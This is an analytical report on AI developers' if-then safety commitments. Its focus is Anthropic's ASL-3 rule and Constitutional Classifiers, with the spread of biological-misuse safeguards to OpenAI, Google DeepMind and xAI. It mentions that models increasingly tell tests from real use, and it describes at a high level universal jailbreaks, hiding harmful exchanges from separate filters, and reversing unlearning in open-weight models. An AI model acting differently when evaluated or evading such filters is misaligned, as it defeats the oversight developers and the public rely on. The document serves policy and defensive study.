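# If-then commitments and pre-agreed triggers to speed adoption of AI safety measures

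## What delays a finished safeguard, and how advance commitments work

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise, made before a danger arrives, to have specified safeguards in place if a specified condition comes true. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from an AI system, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, a monitor for misuse, training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, or protection against theft. Frontier developers, the companies that train models among the most capable of their time, began publishing such promises in September 2023, and lawmakers have since taken up parts of the idea.

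A safeguard that works in a research paper protects nobody until it runs on the systems people use, which can take months. Advance commitments are meant to shorten this delay, and they might do so by pushing a company to hire, build and test before the danger arrives.

### Between the paper and the product

Before a company protects a model, it has to find out that the model needs protecting. It does this with evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, described the problems with these tests in a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank. An informative experiment would test whether novices can complete a harmless laboratory task about as hard as making a weapon with the model's help. That is expensive and slow, so companies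 mostly ask the model questions instead, which is quick but reassuring only if the model does badly. A model may also do much better with a prompt or tool that the testers never tried. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected until after release.

Somebody then has to decide to act, and at some companies it is unclear who. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading developers, criticised Google DeepMind for not specifying which internal body can halt a release independently of the executives, and OpenAI for letting its leadership override its own Safety Advisory Group. They also found that companies rarely define the danger levels in their policies in numbers. If a level is vague, people can argue,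 sincerely or not, that the model hasn't reached it yet, and the engineers may get no instructions until the argument is over.

Engineering time depends heavily on the safeguard. Developers still cannot fully prevent jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, and no one knows when they will. Protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, is slow because it takes many separate practices, as Karnofsky points out in his Carnegie Endowment paper, and a weakness in one can undermine the rest.

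A finished safeguard still has to work inside a product with paying customers. Filters that read requests and answers need extra computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of the computing power used by the system it protects. Unlike the work of writing the software, this overhead continues for as long as the monitor runs. A filter strict enough to stop a weapon-maker will also stop some biologists. Bengio and colleagues note that fixing a model already on sale disrupts the work of the people who rely on it.

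The next step is testing, usually by a "red team" that tries to break the safeguard. The results depend on who attacks, for how many rounds and with which tools, and outsiders have no established way to check before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Waiting for a perfect score would delay the safeguard indefinitely. The November 2025 update on safeguards from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that skilled attackers given ten tries still got past safeguards about half the time. Unless the company sets a pass mark beforehand, testing can drag on, or stop only because the launch date has arrived.

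Getting other companies to adopt a safeguard can take the longest. Developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, so a competitor may have to do much of the work from scratch. It also bears the full burden of the safeguard but gets only part of the benefit, since a user whom one model refuses can try another. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects companies' own statements of this problem. Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and Google DeepMind writes that its framework will protect society only if all relevant organisations offer similar protection. Some safeguards do not transfer at all to companies that publish their model weights, because anyone can then run the model without the company's filters. Bengio and colleagues report in the 2025 update that researchers used fewer than 100 training examples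 to reverse attempts to make such models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

These steps can overlap. A company can hire security staff and build a filter long before any test comes back positive, and starting this work early is the main way a commitment could save time. A commitment can do much less to speed up a safeguard that depends on an unsolved research problem.

### Deployment lag and the exposed period

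There are two useful ways to measure the delay. Deployment lag is the time from when a safeguard is available to when a developer has it working on the systems that need it. The exposed period is the time during which a risky system is in use and its safeguard is not. As formulas:

deployment lag = date the safeguard is in use − date the safeguard is available

exposed period = date the safeguard is in use − date the risky system is in use (or zero, if that is negative)

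In a hypothetical case, researchers show on 1 March that a filter works. A company releases a model that needs it on 1 May and has the filter running on 1 September. The deployment lag is six months and the exposed period is four. If the company had held the model back until 1 September, the exposed period would have been zero, because nobody could have misused the model before its release. The lag would still have been six months, because the engineers would have worked no faster. If the company had instead released the model on 1 May and put enough people on the filter to finish it by 1 June, the lag would have been three months and the exposed period one.

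So a promise to hold back a model can prevent harm without speeding up any safeguard. A safeguard can also go unused for two years before any model requires it, and that long delay exposes no one to the risk it guards against.

In practice, these dates are harder to determine. "Available" might mean that a method worked once in a paper, or that it works at a price and an error rate a company could accept, and a company accused of slowness will prefer the later date. "In use" is also ambiguous, because staff often work with a model before the public does. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI has disclosed that outside testers finished only after a period of broad use within the company. Counting from public release would leave that period out. For theft, even first internal use is too late a starting point, because a thief can copy weights before anyone uses them.

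### Where if-then commitments came from

The general form goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a proposal from a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and then went by the name ARC Evals. A responsible scaling policy, in METR's definition, specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to go on deploying or scaling up its models until the protections improve. METR wanted five things in such a policy:

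- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to continue;
- the protections that the developer needs in order to contain the risk;
- evaluation procedures that catch warning signs promptly;
- a response, including readiness to pause if protections cannot catch up;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer keeps its word and changes to the policy don't happen in a rush or in secret.

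METR published this on 26 September 2023, a week after the frontier developer Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, perhaps the most notable part of the policy was a commitment to pause scaling or delay new models whenever their capabilities outran the company's ability to follow the matching safety procedures.

Karnofsky's 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment describes "if-then commitments", a term he credits to an earlier paper by other researchers. Each one names a dangerous ability and the protections that a developer needs once a model has it, and the developer agrees to hold the model back if those protections aren't ready. In his worked example, the "if" is a model that could coach a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. That person would have a college education, perhaps $50,000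 and six months, no relevant expertise, and a substantial chance of success, for instance above 10%. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only in ways that make even a determined person reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither deploy nor keep the model.

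Karnofsky thought the arrangement could appeal to people who disagree about how soon such models will come. Those who expect them soon get safeguards soon, while those who expect them late or never have agreed to little more than some testing. More relevant to delay, he also argued that a company that has made the promise can work backwards from its own forecast. If it expects models with the dangerous ability in N years, it has to have its jailbreak defences and security ready by then, so it needs to staff those teams now.

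One objection is that careful companies will slow down while careless ones rush ahead. Both METR and Karnofsky answered it with an escape clause. METR's version may, in some scenarios, let a developer carry on if it finds the risk from its competitors unacceptable and has tried everything else. But the developer must tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its own scaling is no longer safe. Because this is embarrassing to admit, a company has a reason not to use the clause lightly. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute argue that developers' current policies, which relax requirements when competitors do not apply similar ones, encourage a race to the bottom. An escape clause that doesn't require the admission seems to me to let a company copy its least careful competitor, which makes it much weaker than what METR proposed.

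### What sets a commitment off

Karnofsky's example uses a capability trigger, which is met when a model can do something dangerous. Using such a trigger involves all the difficulties of noticing that a model has the ability. The trigger's wording also matters. Anterola and colleagues compared the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks and found that OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much extra harm to expect. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's "High" threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. One remedy is a buffer, which requires the safeguards when tests suggest that the model is close to having the ability, or when testers can't rule out that it already does.

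*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) limits capability triggers to safeguards that are costly or need long preparation. If a measure is quick and cheap, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk looks at all plausible. Tying a cheap, finished filter to a capability trigger could even delay it, because the company could then justify waiting for the trigger.

An availability trigger is a condition that is met when a safeguard exists and works well enough. A company might promise that once a monitor catches 95% of a certain kind of attack with a compute overhead below 5%, it will have the monitor running within six months. This promise targets deployment lag directly, because the six months start when the safeguard becomes available. The promise is weak if the company itself decides whether the safeguard works well enough, because it can then put off the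 deadline indefinitely by judging that it doesn't.

A dated commitment is a promise to have a safeguard in use by a fixed date, whatever the models can do by then. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a similar goal. On 19 February 2026, the company set a goal of building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method that could find as many jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty, which rewards outside testers, could find together. It finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The main advantage of a fixed date is that it is easy to check. But Anthropic chose both the goal and the date, already had a technical path in mind, and could have revised the goal, so the early finish doesn't show whether the deadline sped up the work.

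### What holds a company to its word

Most if-then commitments so far are voluntary. Concern for reputation, pressure from staff and perhaps the board encourage a company to keep them, but the company can rewrite them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, starting in September 2023 and ending with version 3.4. Revisions do not always weaken a policy, and METR wanted policies to improve with experience. Still, the Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

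A contract lets another party enforce a commitment. A customer can refuse to pay for a system that lacks an agreed safeguard, or an insurer can refuse to cover it. But a contract binds only those who signed it, while a law binds every company within its scope. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This makes a company's own promises legally binding but leaves the company much of the choice of what to promise.

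Neither METR nor Karnofsky expected voluntary promises to be enough. METR called them a first step and said they were no substitute for regulation. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper sketched how regulation might follow: companies experiment for a year or two, standards and outside audits come next, and lawmakers then base rules on what has proved practical.

### The safety frameworks

Developers usually publish their commitments in a safety framework, a document that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also lists twelve. All twelve documents include safeguards on deployment, and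 eleven cover the security of model weights. By METR's count, only nine set capability thresholds; those from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA commit to safeguards without a clear condition for applying them. Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. None of the nine common elements that METR identifies is an availability trigger. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, that had signed an international pledge to publish a framework but had not yet done so. By June 2026, five of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had a framework. The other four, DeepSeek, Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name), Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had none.

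### How one could tell that a commitment saved time

Showing that a commitment saved time requires an estimate of when the safeguard would have come into use without the commitment. Nobody can observe that date, so the evidence has to be indirect.

The most helpful evidence on whether if-then commitments lead to safeguards would be a comparison with similar companies that made no commitment. In 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each added stronger safeguards to new models after tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon, as Bengio and colleagues describe in their 2025 update. An if-then commitment should produce this result, but all three companies had frameworks, so comparing them with one another cannot show what difference a commitment made. Developers without frameworks are a poor comparison because they work under different laws and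 mostly with less capable models. Cautious companies are also probably readier both to make commitments and to install safeguards, in which case their caution explains both.

Earlier trends can show whether the lag was already shrinking before anyone made a commitment. In AI, more than half of the twelve frameworks date from 2025, and in 2024 Karnofsky still thought that even the best models probably lacked the dangerous abilities in question. There are therefore few earlier cases in which a company needed the stronger safeguards but had not promised to install them.

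Anthropic has said, in a statement quoted in the Carnegie Endowment paper, that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the next level of its policy in time. Hiring people before the danger arrives is the kind of effect a commitment should have. But the company has an interest in showing that its policy works, and its statement gives no dates. An internal schedule showing that the commitment led the company to finish a filter sooner or delay a launch would be stronger evidence.

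Outsiders seldom see such schedules. According to Bengio and colleagues, the evidence in 2026 had gaps on how far companies keep their voluntary commitments and what gets in the way. Their 2025 update cites one study of earlier pledges, which found that companies did best on marking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Weight security is among the safeguards that need the longest preparation, so an early promise should have helped there more than almost anywhere else.

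## Anthropic's ASL-3 rule and its jailbreak classifiers

Anthropic and Holden Karnofsky, who now works there, both credit an if-then commitment with producing Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that stop the company's Claude models from helping people make biological weapons. The commitment is the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) rule in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic published the rule in September 2023 and put the filters into use in May 2025.

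### What the rule required

Anthropic (2023) based its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and put its then-current model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. A later model would reach ASL-3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of a deliberate catastrophe beyond what search engines and textbooks already allowed, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. The company would count any ability that someone could bring out with extra training costing less than 1% of the original training. That much training can almost certainly remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so such refusals would not be enough to keep a model below the threshold.

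Before releasing an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to have experts attack it with its protections on. World-class specialists would work with prompt engineers for at least many dozens of hours on each topic, including chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could release the model only if they failed to get help good enough to significantly enable a catastrophe. As Anthropic pointed out when it announced the policy, this is stricter than a promise only to run such a test, because a company could keep that promise and still release the model whatever the result.

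The policy also listed protections that the company had to build:

- automated detection of attempts at catastrophic misuse, by classifiers or similar tools, with records kept for at least 30 days;
- the same detection for use inside Anthropic and its distribution partners;
- special access for a few vetted users whose legitimate work needs the dangerous abilities;
- prompt repair of newly discovered jailbreaks;
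- contracts that bind distribution partners to the same or similar safety measures.

Anthropic was to delay the model if the protections weren't ready. The company called the main requirements "difficult, binding constraints" and guessed that they might start to matter within a year or two. When it made the commitment, Anthropic and its distribution partners already used classifiers to look for harmful prompts and answers. But according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), almost anyone could still find and use a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject.

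### How the classifiers work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) focuses mainly on universal jailbreaks, which reliably get past a model's safeguards on every question and so in effect remove them. A trick that works on only one question is of limited use to a novice trying to make a weapon, because the process takes many steps and a novice can't easily tell a right answer from a wrong one.

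The researchers begin with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filters should block and what they should allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed topics include common medicines and school chemistry. The list includes allowed topics because the filters would otherwise refuse far too much.

A language model not trained to refuse then writes large numbers of questions on the listed topics, with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers produce more examples by having models translate these, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also prompt a model to invent new attacks, and they add ordinary harmless questions from contractors.

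These examples serve to train two filters, each of them a language model. The input filter checks the user's request. The output filter checks the answer while the main model is still writing it, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If p(n) is the estimate after n tokens, the system cuts the answer off as soon as

p(n) > threshold

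A lower threshold stops more attacks, and more harmless answers as well. In training, the output filter gets every opening stretch of an example answer and has to predict the label of the whole answer, y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. Training reduces this quantity:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + sum over n of cross-entropy(y, p(n))

The sum grows whenever an estimate at any point in the answer is far from the correct label. The first term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary penalty for mispredicting the next token, and it preserves the filter's ability to process language. A filter trained this way can stop an answer partway through, so users don't have to wait for a check on the finished text.

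### What the tests found

Sharma and colleagues first had people attack a prototype. Through the bug bounty company HackerOne, they invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants submitted 113 reports, but none contained a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten questions. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

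The researchers then built a more practical version, with smaller filters, a longer list of permitted topics and new thresholds. Anthropic's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports a test on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, in which the filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, though the increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

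So the version that was practical for a company to run had faced only automated attacks, while human testers had attacked one that refused nearly half of all requests. Anthropic partly filled this gap with a public contest. For a week in February 2025, it let anyone try to get past filters meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats with the system, and for five days nobody got answers to all eight questions. Then four people did, one of them with what Anthropic judged a universal jailbreak.

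The contest was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had an automatic grader that showed when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not repair the filters during the contest. The four still needed an average of about 50 hours each. The filters turned something almost anyone could do into more than a week's work for a skilled person, which is a large improvement but would not stop a patient expert.

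### Activation and the lag

The main dates, from Anthropic's log of policy versions, the research announcement and Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, are these:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | The first policy takes effect, with the ASL-3 rule |
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic publishes a non-binding plan for ASL-3 safeguards, including filters on prompts and answers |
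| January 2025 | Sharma and colleagues release their paper |
| 3 February 2025 | Anthropic announces the results and opens the public contest |
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic announces ASL-3 protections with its new model, Claude Opus 4 |

Activation came 611 days, or about 20 months, after the rule. The deployment lag was shorter, because in 2023 nobody had a filter that met the rule. If the safeguard became available on 3 February 2025, the lag was 108 days. It would be shorter still if measured from when the production filters were ready. The practical version in the paper dealt with chemical weapons, while the filters on Opus 4 at first covered only biological ones, so the engineers still had to train and test a new version.

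Anthropic publicly released Opus 4 and its filters together, so the exposed period for biological misuse was zero, assuming no earlier model had needed the filters. Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold. The 2023 rule also covered chemical weapons, but Opus 4 still relied on older protections against those, such as refusal training.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put the stronger ASL-3 protections on its next top model whether or not tests showed a need for them, so that they would be ready in time and it could start improving them early. Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on some tests related to weapons, and some outside testers found it unlike any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that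 the model needed ASL-3 protections, but could not rule it out. It said it might remove them if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

By then the company had also changed the standard. The 2023 policy required that experts fail to get seriously dangerous help, while the 2025 wording required that realistic attackers be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" it. In its safeguards report, Anthropic interpreted this as requiring significant obstacles to the most likely routes to harm. Its testers had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and the company said it could fix them all. It expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days.

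Opus 4 would arguably have failed the 2023 test. Anthropic's best defense is that a jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse. In a small trial, 24 people with scientific training but no experience in biology tried to plan how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, one had an unguarded model, and one had a guarded model and a working jailbreak. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, while the group with the unguarded model did significantly better. But with only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, and Anthropic warned against assuming that other jailbreaks worsen answers as much. The lag may therefore have been short partly because the standard was easier, as well as because the work was fast.

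According to the same report, when someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have a model write many variations on it and train a new filter on them. In a test on about 16,000 old attack prompts, this cut the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Even with this method, getting a new filter into the product could take days, although training took only 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one or two hours.

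### Cheaper filters, and their gaps in 2026

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the computing power the early filters needed had limited their practical use. They also found that attackers could hide a harmful exchange from filters that looked at the request and the answer separately. Their first remedy was a single filter that reads the answer together with the request. This was more robust but needed 50% more computing power.

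They then reduced the compute needed by splitting the work between two filters. The first checks everything, and the second, which uses more compute, checks only what the first flags. In the newest version, the first filter is a linear probe, a simple calculation on the internal activity of the model that is writing the answer. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already produced that activity. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second filter.

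| System | Computing cost (earlier filters = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier separate filters | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Single filter on the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The earlier filters added roughly 24% to the cost of running a model, according to the 2025 paper, while the newest add less than 1%. There is less evidence that the newest are more robust. Attackers found one serious weakness in the newest system, compared with about four expected at the rate for the earliest filters, but a difference that small could be due to chance. Attackers found no universal jailbreak for the newest system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find some for the two-stage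 version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A filter that blocks only one request in 2,000 overall may still block a large share of biologists' requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false alarms. It continued to block work with both peaceful and military uses, such as virology and toxicology.

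News of a more serious gap came a week later. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) described the company's disclosure that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Anthropic also downgraded a verdict from its February risk report. Contractors are presumably easier to trace than the general public, so the danger was probably smaller than the number of exchanges suggests. Still, Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to apply automated detection to internal use too.

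Anthropic has reported misuse of the kind that the filters are meant to prevent. In September 2026 it said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. By then the company had put stronger limits in its latest models on biological research with possible weapons uses, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI* (2026).

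### Why Karnofsky thinks the rule mattered

Karnofsky began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year after the company adopted it, and joined the staff in January 2025. In February 2026 he wrote, in a personal capacity, that Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy.

Part of his explanation concerns research. Anthropic's researchers gave priority to Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on the company to resist jailbreaks. But he gives more weight to what happened outside the research team. A filter protects the product only if many departments do their part, and each has its own managers, deadlines and opinions about what is dangerous. He lists these tasks:

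- building the filters into the systems that serve customers;
- keeping those systems fast and cheap while the filters stay strong enough;
- changing the systems again each time the filters change;
- answering customers whose harmless work the filters block;
- deciding which customers get exemptions;
- getting partners that host Claude on their own platforms to run the same filters under the same rules.

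A hosting partner without the filters or a careless exemption could undo the other protections by giving attackers an easy way in. Karnofsky expects that without a common goal, some teams would have cared and others not, and protection would have been weak. Because of the rule, all the teams knew that the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal. Staff had to consult a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, on decisions that might affect it, and the officer met regularly with the departments involved.

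The safeguards report had a similar effect after activation. When someone proposed a new exemption or a change to the filters, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. Karnofsky thinks the policy worked mostly through this kind of friction and the prospect of public embarrassment. He thinks it never made people sacrifice everything else to the safety goals, even though it threatened to delay new models.

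### Testing the claim

Everyone cited here as saying that the policy led Anthropic to develop the filters works for the company. Anthropic (2026) also says this, and adds that the cost was reasonable, but it was announcing a new version of the policy and had a reason to present the old one as a partial success. Karnofsky helped invent such policies, but he sharply criticises other parts of this one and led the work of replacing it, so he is not simply an advocate for them.

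Older documents partly support the claim. The October 2024 plan describes filters on prompts and answers, including checks on each answer as the model wrote it, seven months before Anthropic activated them. Sharma and colleagues state in a footnote that they did the work as part of the company's commitments under the policy. Anthropic therefore didn't invent the connection afterwards. But a company may present work as part of a policy even if it would have done that work anyway, and no public document shows that the rule changed a schedule or a budget.

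Even without the rule, Anthropic would very likely have had some filter against weapons questions by 2025 or 2026, and would have fixed jailbreaks that attracted bad publicity. It presents itself as a careful company, and a biological attack planned with Claude would severely damage its reputation and perhaps its legal position. It was already running a classifier before the policy existed. Other developers have since adopted similar filters, although the leading ones had their own safety frameworks.

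It is less clear that these motives would have produced filters this strong this early. The filters use computing power and annoy paying biologists, and few customers would notice if they were weaker. When Anthropic activated its filters, highly effective universal jailbreaks were still widely known for most models without such protection. Years of ordinary commercial and reputational pressure had not solved the problem. This failure is the best evidence for Karnofsky's claim, but it isn't decisive, because earlier models were less dangerous and companies had less to fear from a jailbreak. The rule probably helped most with routine work, such as treating hosting partners and exemptions consistently, which no single team would otherwise have had much reason to insist on.

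Nobody has shown that the rule's condition was ever met. More than nine months after Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections, and after a large controlled trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. This hardly matters for the speed of adoption, and may even count in the rule's favour, because the company prepared early and acted on a suspicion. But it makes the benefit hard to estimate. If Opus 4 could not have helped a novice build a weapon, the filters prevented little at first and served mainly as practice for later models.

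Karnofsky is unsure whether the goal deserved so much effort. Strong protection on a few topics may be less valuable than moderate protection on many, and the people who spent months on these filters could have worked on other risks. A public commitment can get a safeguard finished sooner partly because it makes a company reluctant to reconsider its priorities. Anthropic had to choose this commitment in 2023, before it knew which dangers would be most urgent.

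## How biological-misuse safeguards spread to other developers

Anthropic began using its filters on 22 May 2025. Within about ten weeks, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each released a model with new safeguards to keep it from helping with biological weapons, and each described the safeguards as a precaution. Both companies had published frameworks with a trigger for this danger. Some other companies had too, but much less is known about them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its model weights, had no framework. If triggers speed up adoption, companies with triggers should have protected their models sooner than companies without them.

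### OpenAI's High designation

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two upper danger levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is rated High if it could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training, enabling them to create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) commits the company not to release such a model until it is confident that it has reduced the risks enough, even if that means a delay or fewer features.

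In February 2025, OpenAI rated its web research tool only "medium" in its *Deep research System Card*, but described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. OpenAI's framework at the time barred the release of any model that still rated above medium with safeguards in place. The company expected to cross that threshold soon and wrote that it was investing more in safeguards.

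On 16 April OpenAI released two new models, o3 and o4-mini, with a monitor that could block answers about biological and chemical threats. Experts had spent about 1,000 hours trying to draw out dangerous answers and had flagged 309 unsafe conversations. When OpenAI tested the monitor on these conversations, the monitor missed four. The test was fairly easy, because real attackers can try something else after the monitor blocks them. But the framework did not require the monitor, because OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of internal leaders, had judged both models to be below High.

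On 18 June OpenAI announced that it expected upcoming models to reach High in biology. It set no date, but its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI also said in the announcement that running early versions of its safeguards on real o3 traffic had let it improve the software and fix problems in how staff reviewed flagged conversations.

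The first High launch, on 17 July, 29 days later, was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code to complete tasks for the user. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It still treated the model as High because a series of small improvements could together move a model past the High threshold, even if no single one looked important.

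The test results were mixed. Seven outside experts tried a version of the agent without the usual refusals and thought it could help graduate students and researchers from other fields a great deal. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, gave the agent ten very hard questions that depended on searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. On tasks that didn't need such searching, it did about as well as o3.

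The new safeguards covered all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then checked whether the content was dangerous. In tests, the classifier caught 96% of biology content. The reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous material in a deliberately hard test set, which included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed. About a third of what it flagged was harmless. OpenAI also banned users who sought help with weapons.

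The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the product before the launch, and OpenAI patched all seven. The company gave people without a biology background quizzes on making anthrax and abrin, a plant toxin. On abrin, they averaged 50.5% with the guarded agent and 44.7% with only search engines and similar resources. On anthrax, they averaged 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI had designed the study to detect a large effect, so it could have missed a modest one.

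ChatGPT agent may not have been much more dangerous than o3, the model before it. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a LessWrong post, reports that the two performed similarly on OpenAI's tests for dangerous abilities. According to the post, ChatGPT agent was also the first model whose release OpenAI justified by its safeguards, since earlier models had supposedly been too weak to need them. The similar results suggest that OpenAI had considerable freedom in deciding which model to call High. A stricter reader of the framework might have applied the label to o3, and would then consider protection to have been too weak, though not absent, during the 92 days between the two launches.

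OpenAI has continued to use the designation for later models, applying it to gpt-5-thinking in August 2025 and to the models in its *GPT-5.6 August Update* a year later.

### Google DeepMind's early warning

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, according to the version list in its *Frontier Safety*. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a significant risk of severe harm. The company sets an alert threshold below each level, a kind of buffer that other frameworks also use.

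Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, released on 1 August 2025, was the first Google model to reach the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The main evidence came from 15 experts, eight of them internal, who judged that the model would help an attacker substantially more than a web search at some stages. Google DeepMind wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) that it needed more study to tell whether the model had reached the critical level.

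Google launched the model with measures that block dangerous answers and a separate system that reviews usage afterwards and passes suspicious cases to human experts. This review is too slow to stop an answer, but it can lead to a ban and show where the blocking fails. An internal council reviewed the safety argument before launch. Google published no figures on how often the blocking works, so its strength cannot be compared with that of OpenAI's monitors.

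In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published in November, Google DeepMind concluded that the alarm had been false and that Deep Think had not reached the critical level. By then it had also changed the definition of that level, which now concerned the additional harm to expect in particular scenarios rather than help that substantially increased a poorly resourced attacker's ability to cause mass casualties. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, presented such changes as a way to concentrate the strictest measures on the most critical threats.

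Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on a set of laboratory-biology questions but did not reach the alert threshold under the revised framework. Google kept safeguards in place for it anyway. The alert may therefore have led Google to adopt a safeguard that it kept after the original reason no longer applied.

### xAI, Meta and DeepSeek

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was working under a Risk Management Framework by 20 August 2025, the date on xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). A month later, xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) described a basic refusal policy for harmful requests. In xAI's tests the model answered almost none of them, even when the testers added jailbreaks. A refusal policy is a weaker kind of protection than a separate filter, because a jailbreak that persuades the model defeats it completely. By April 2026, in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company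 was testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities under a renamed framework.

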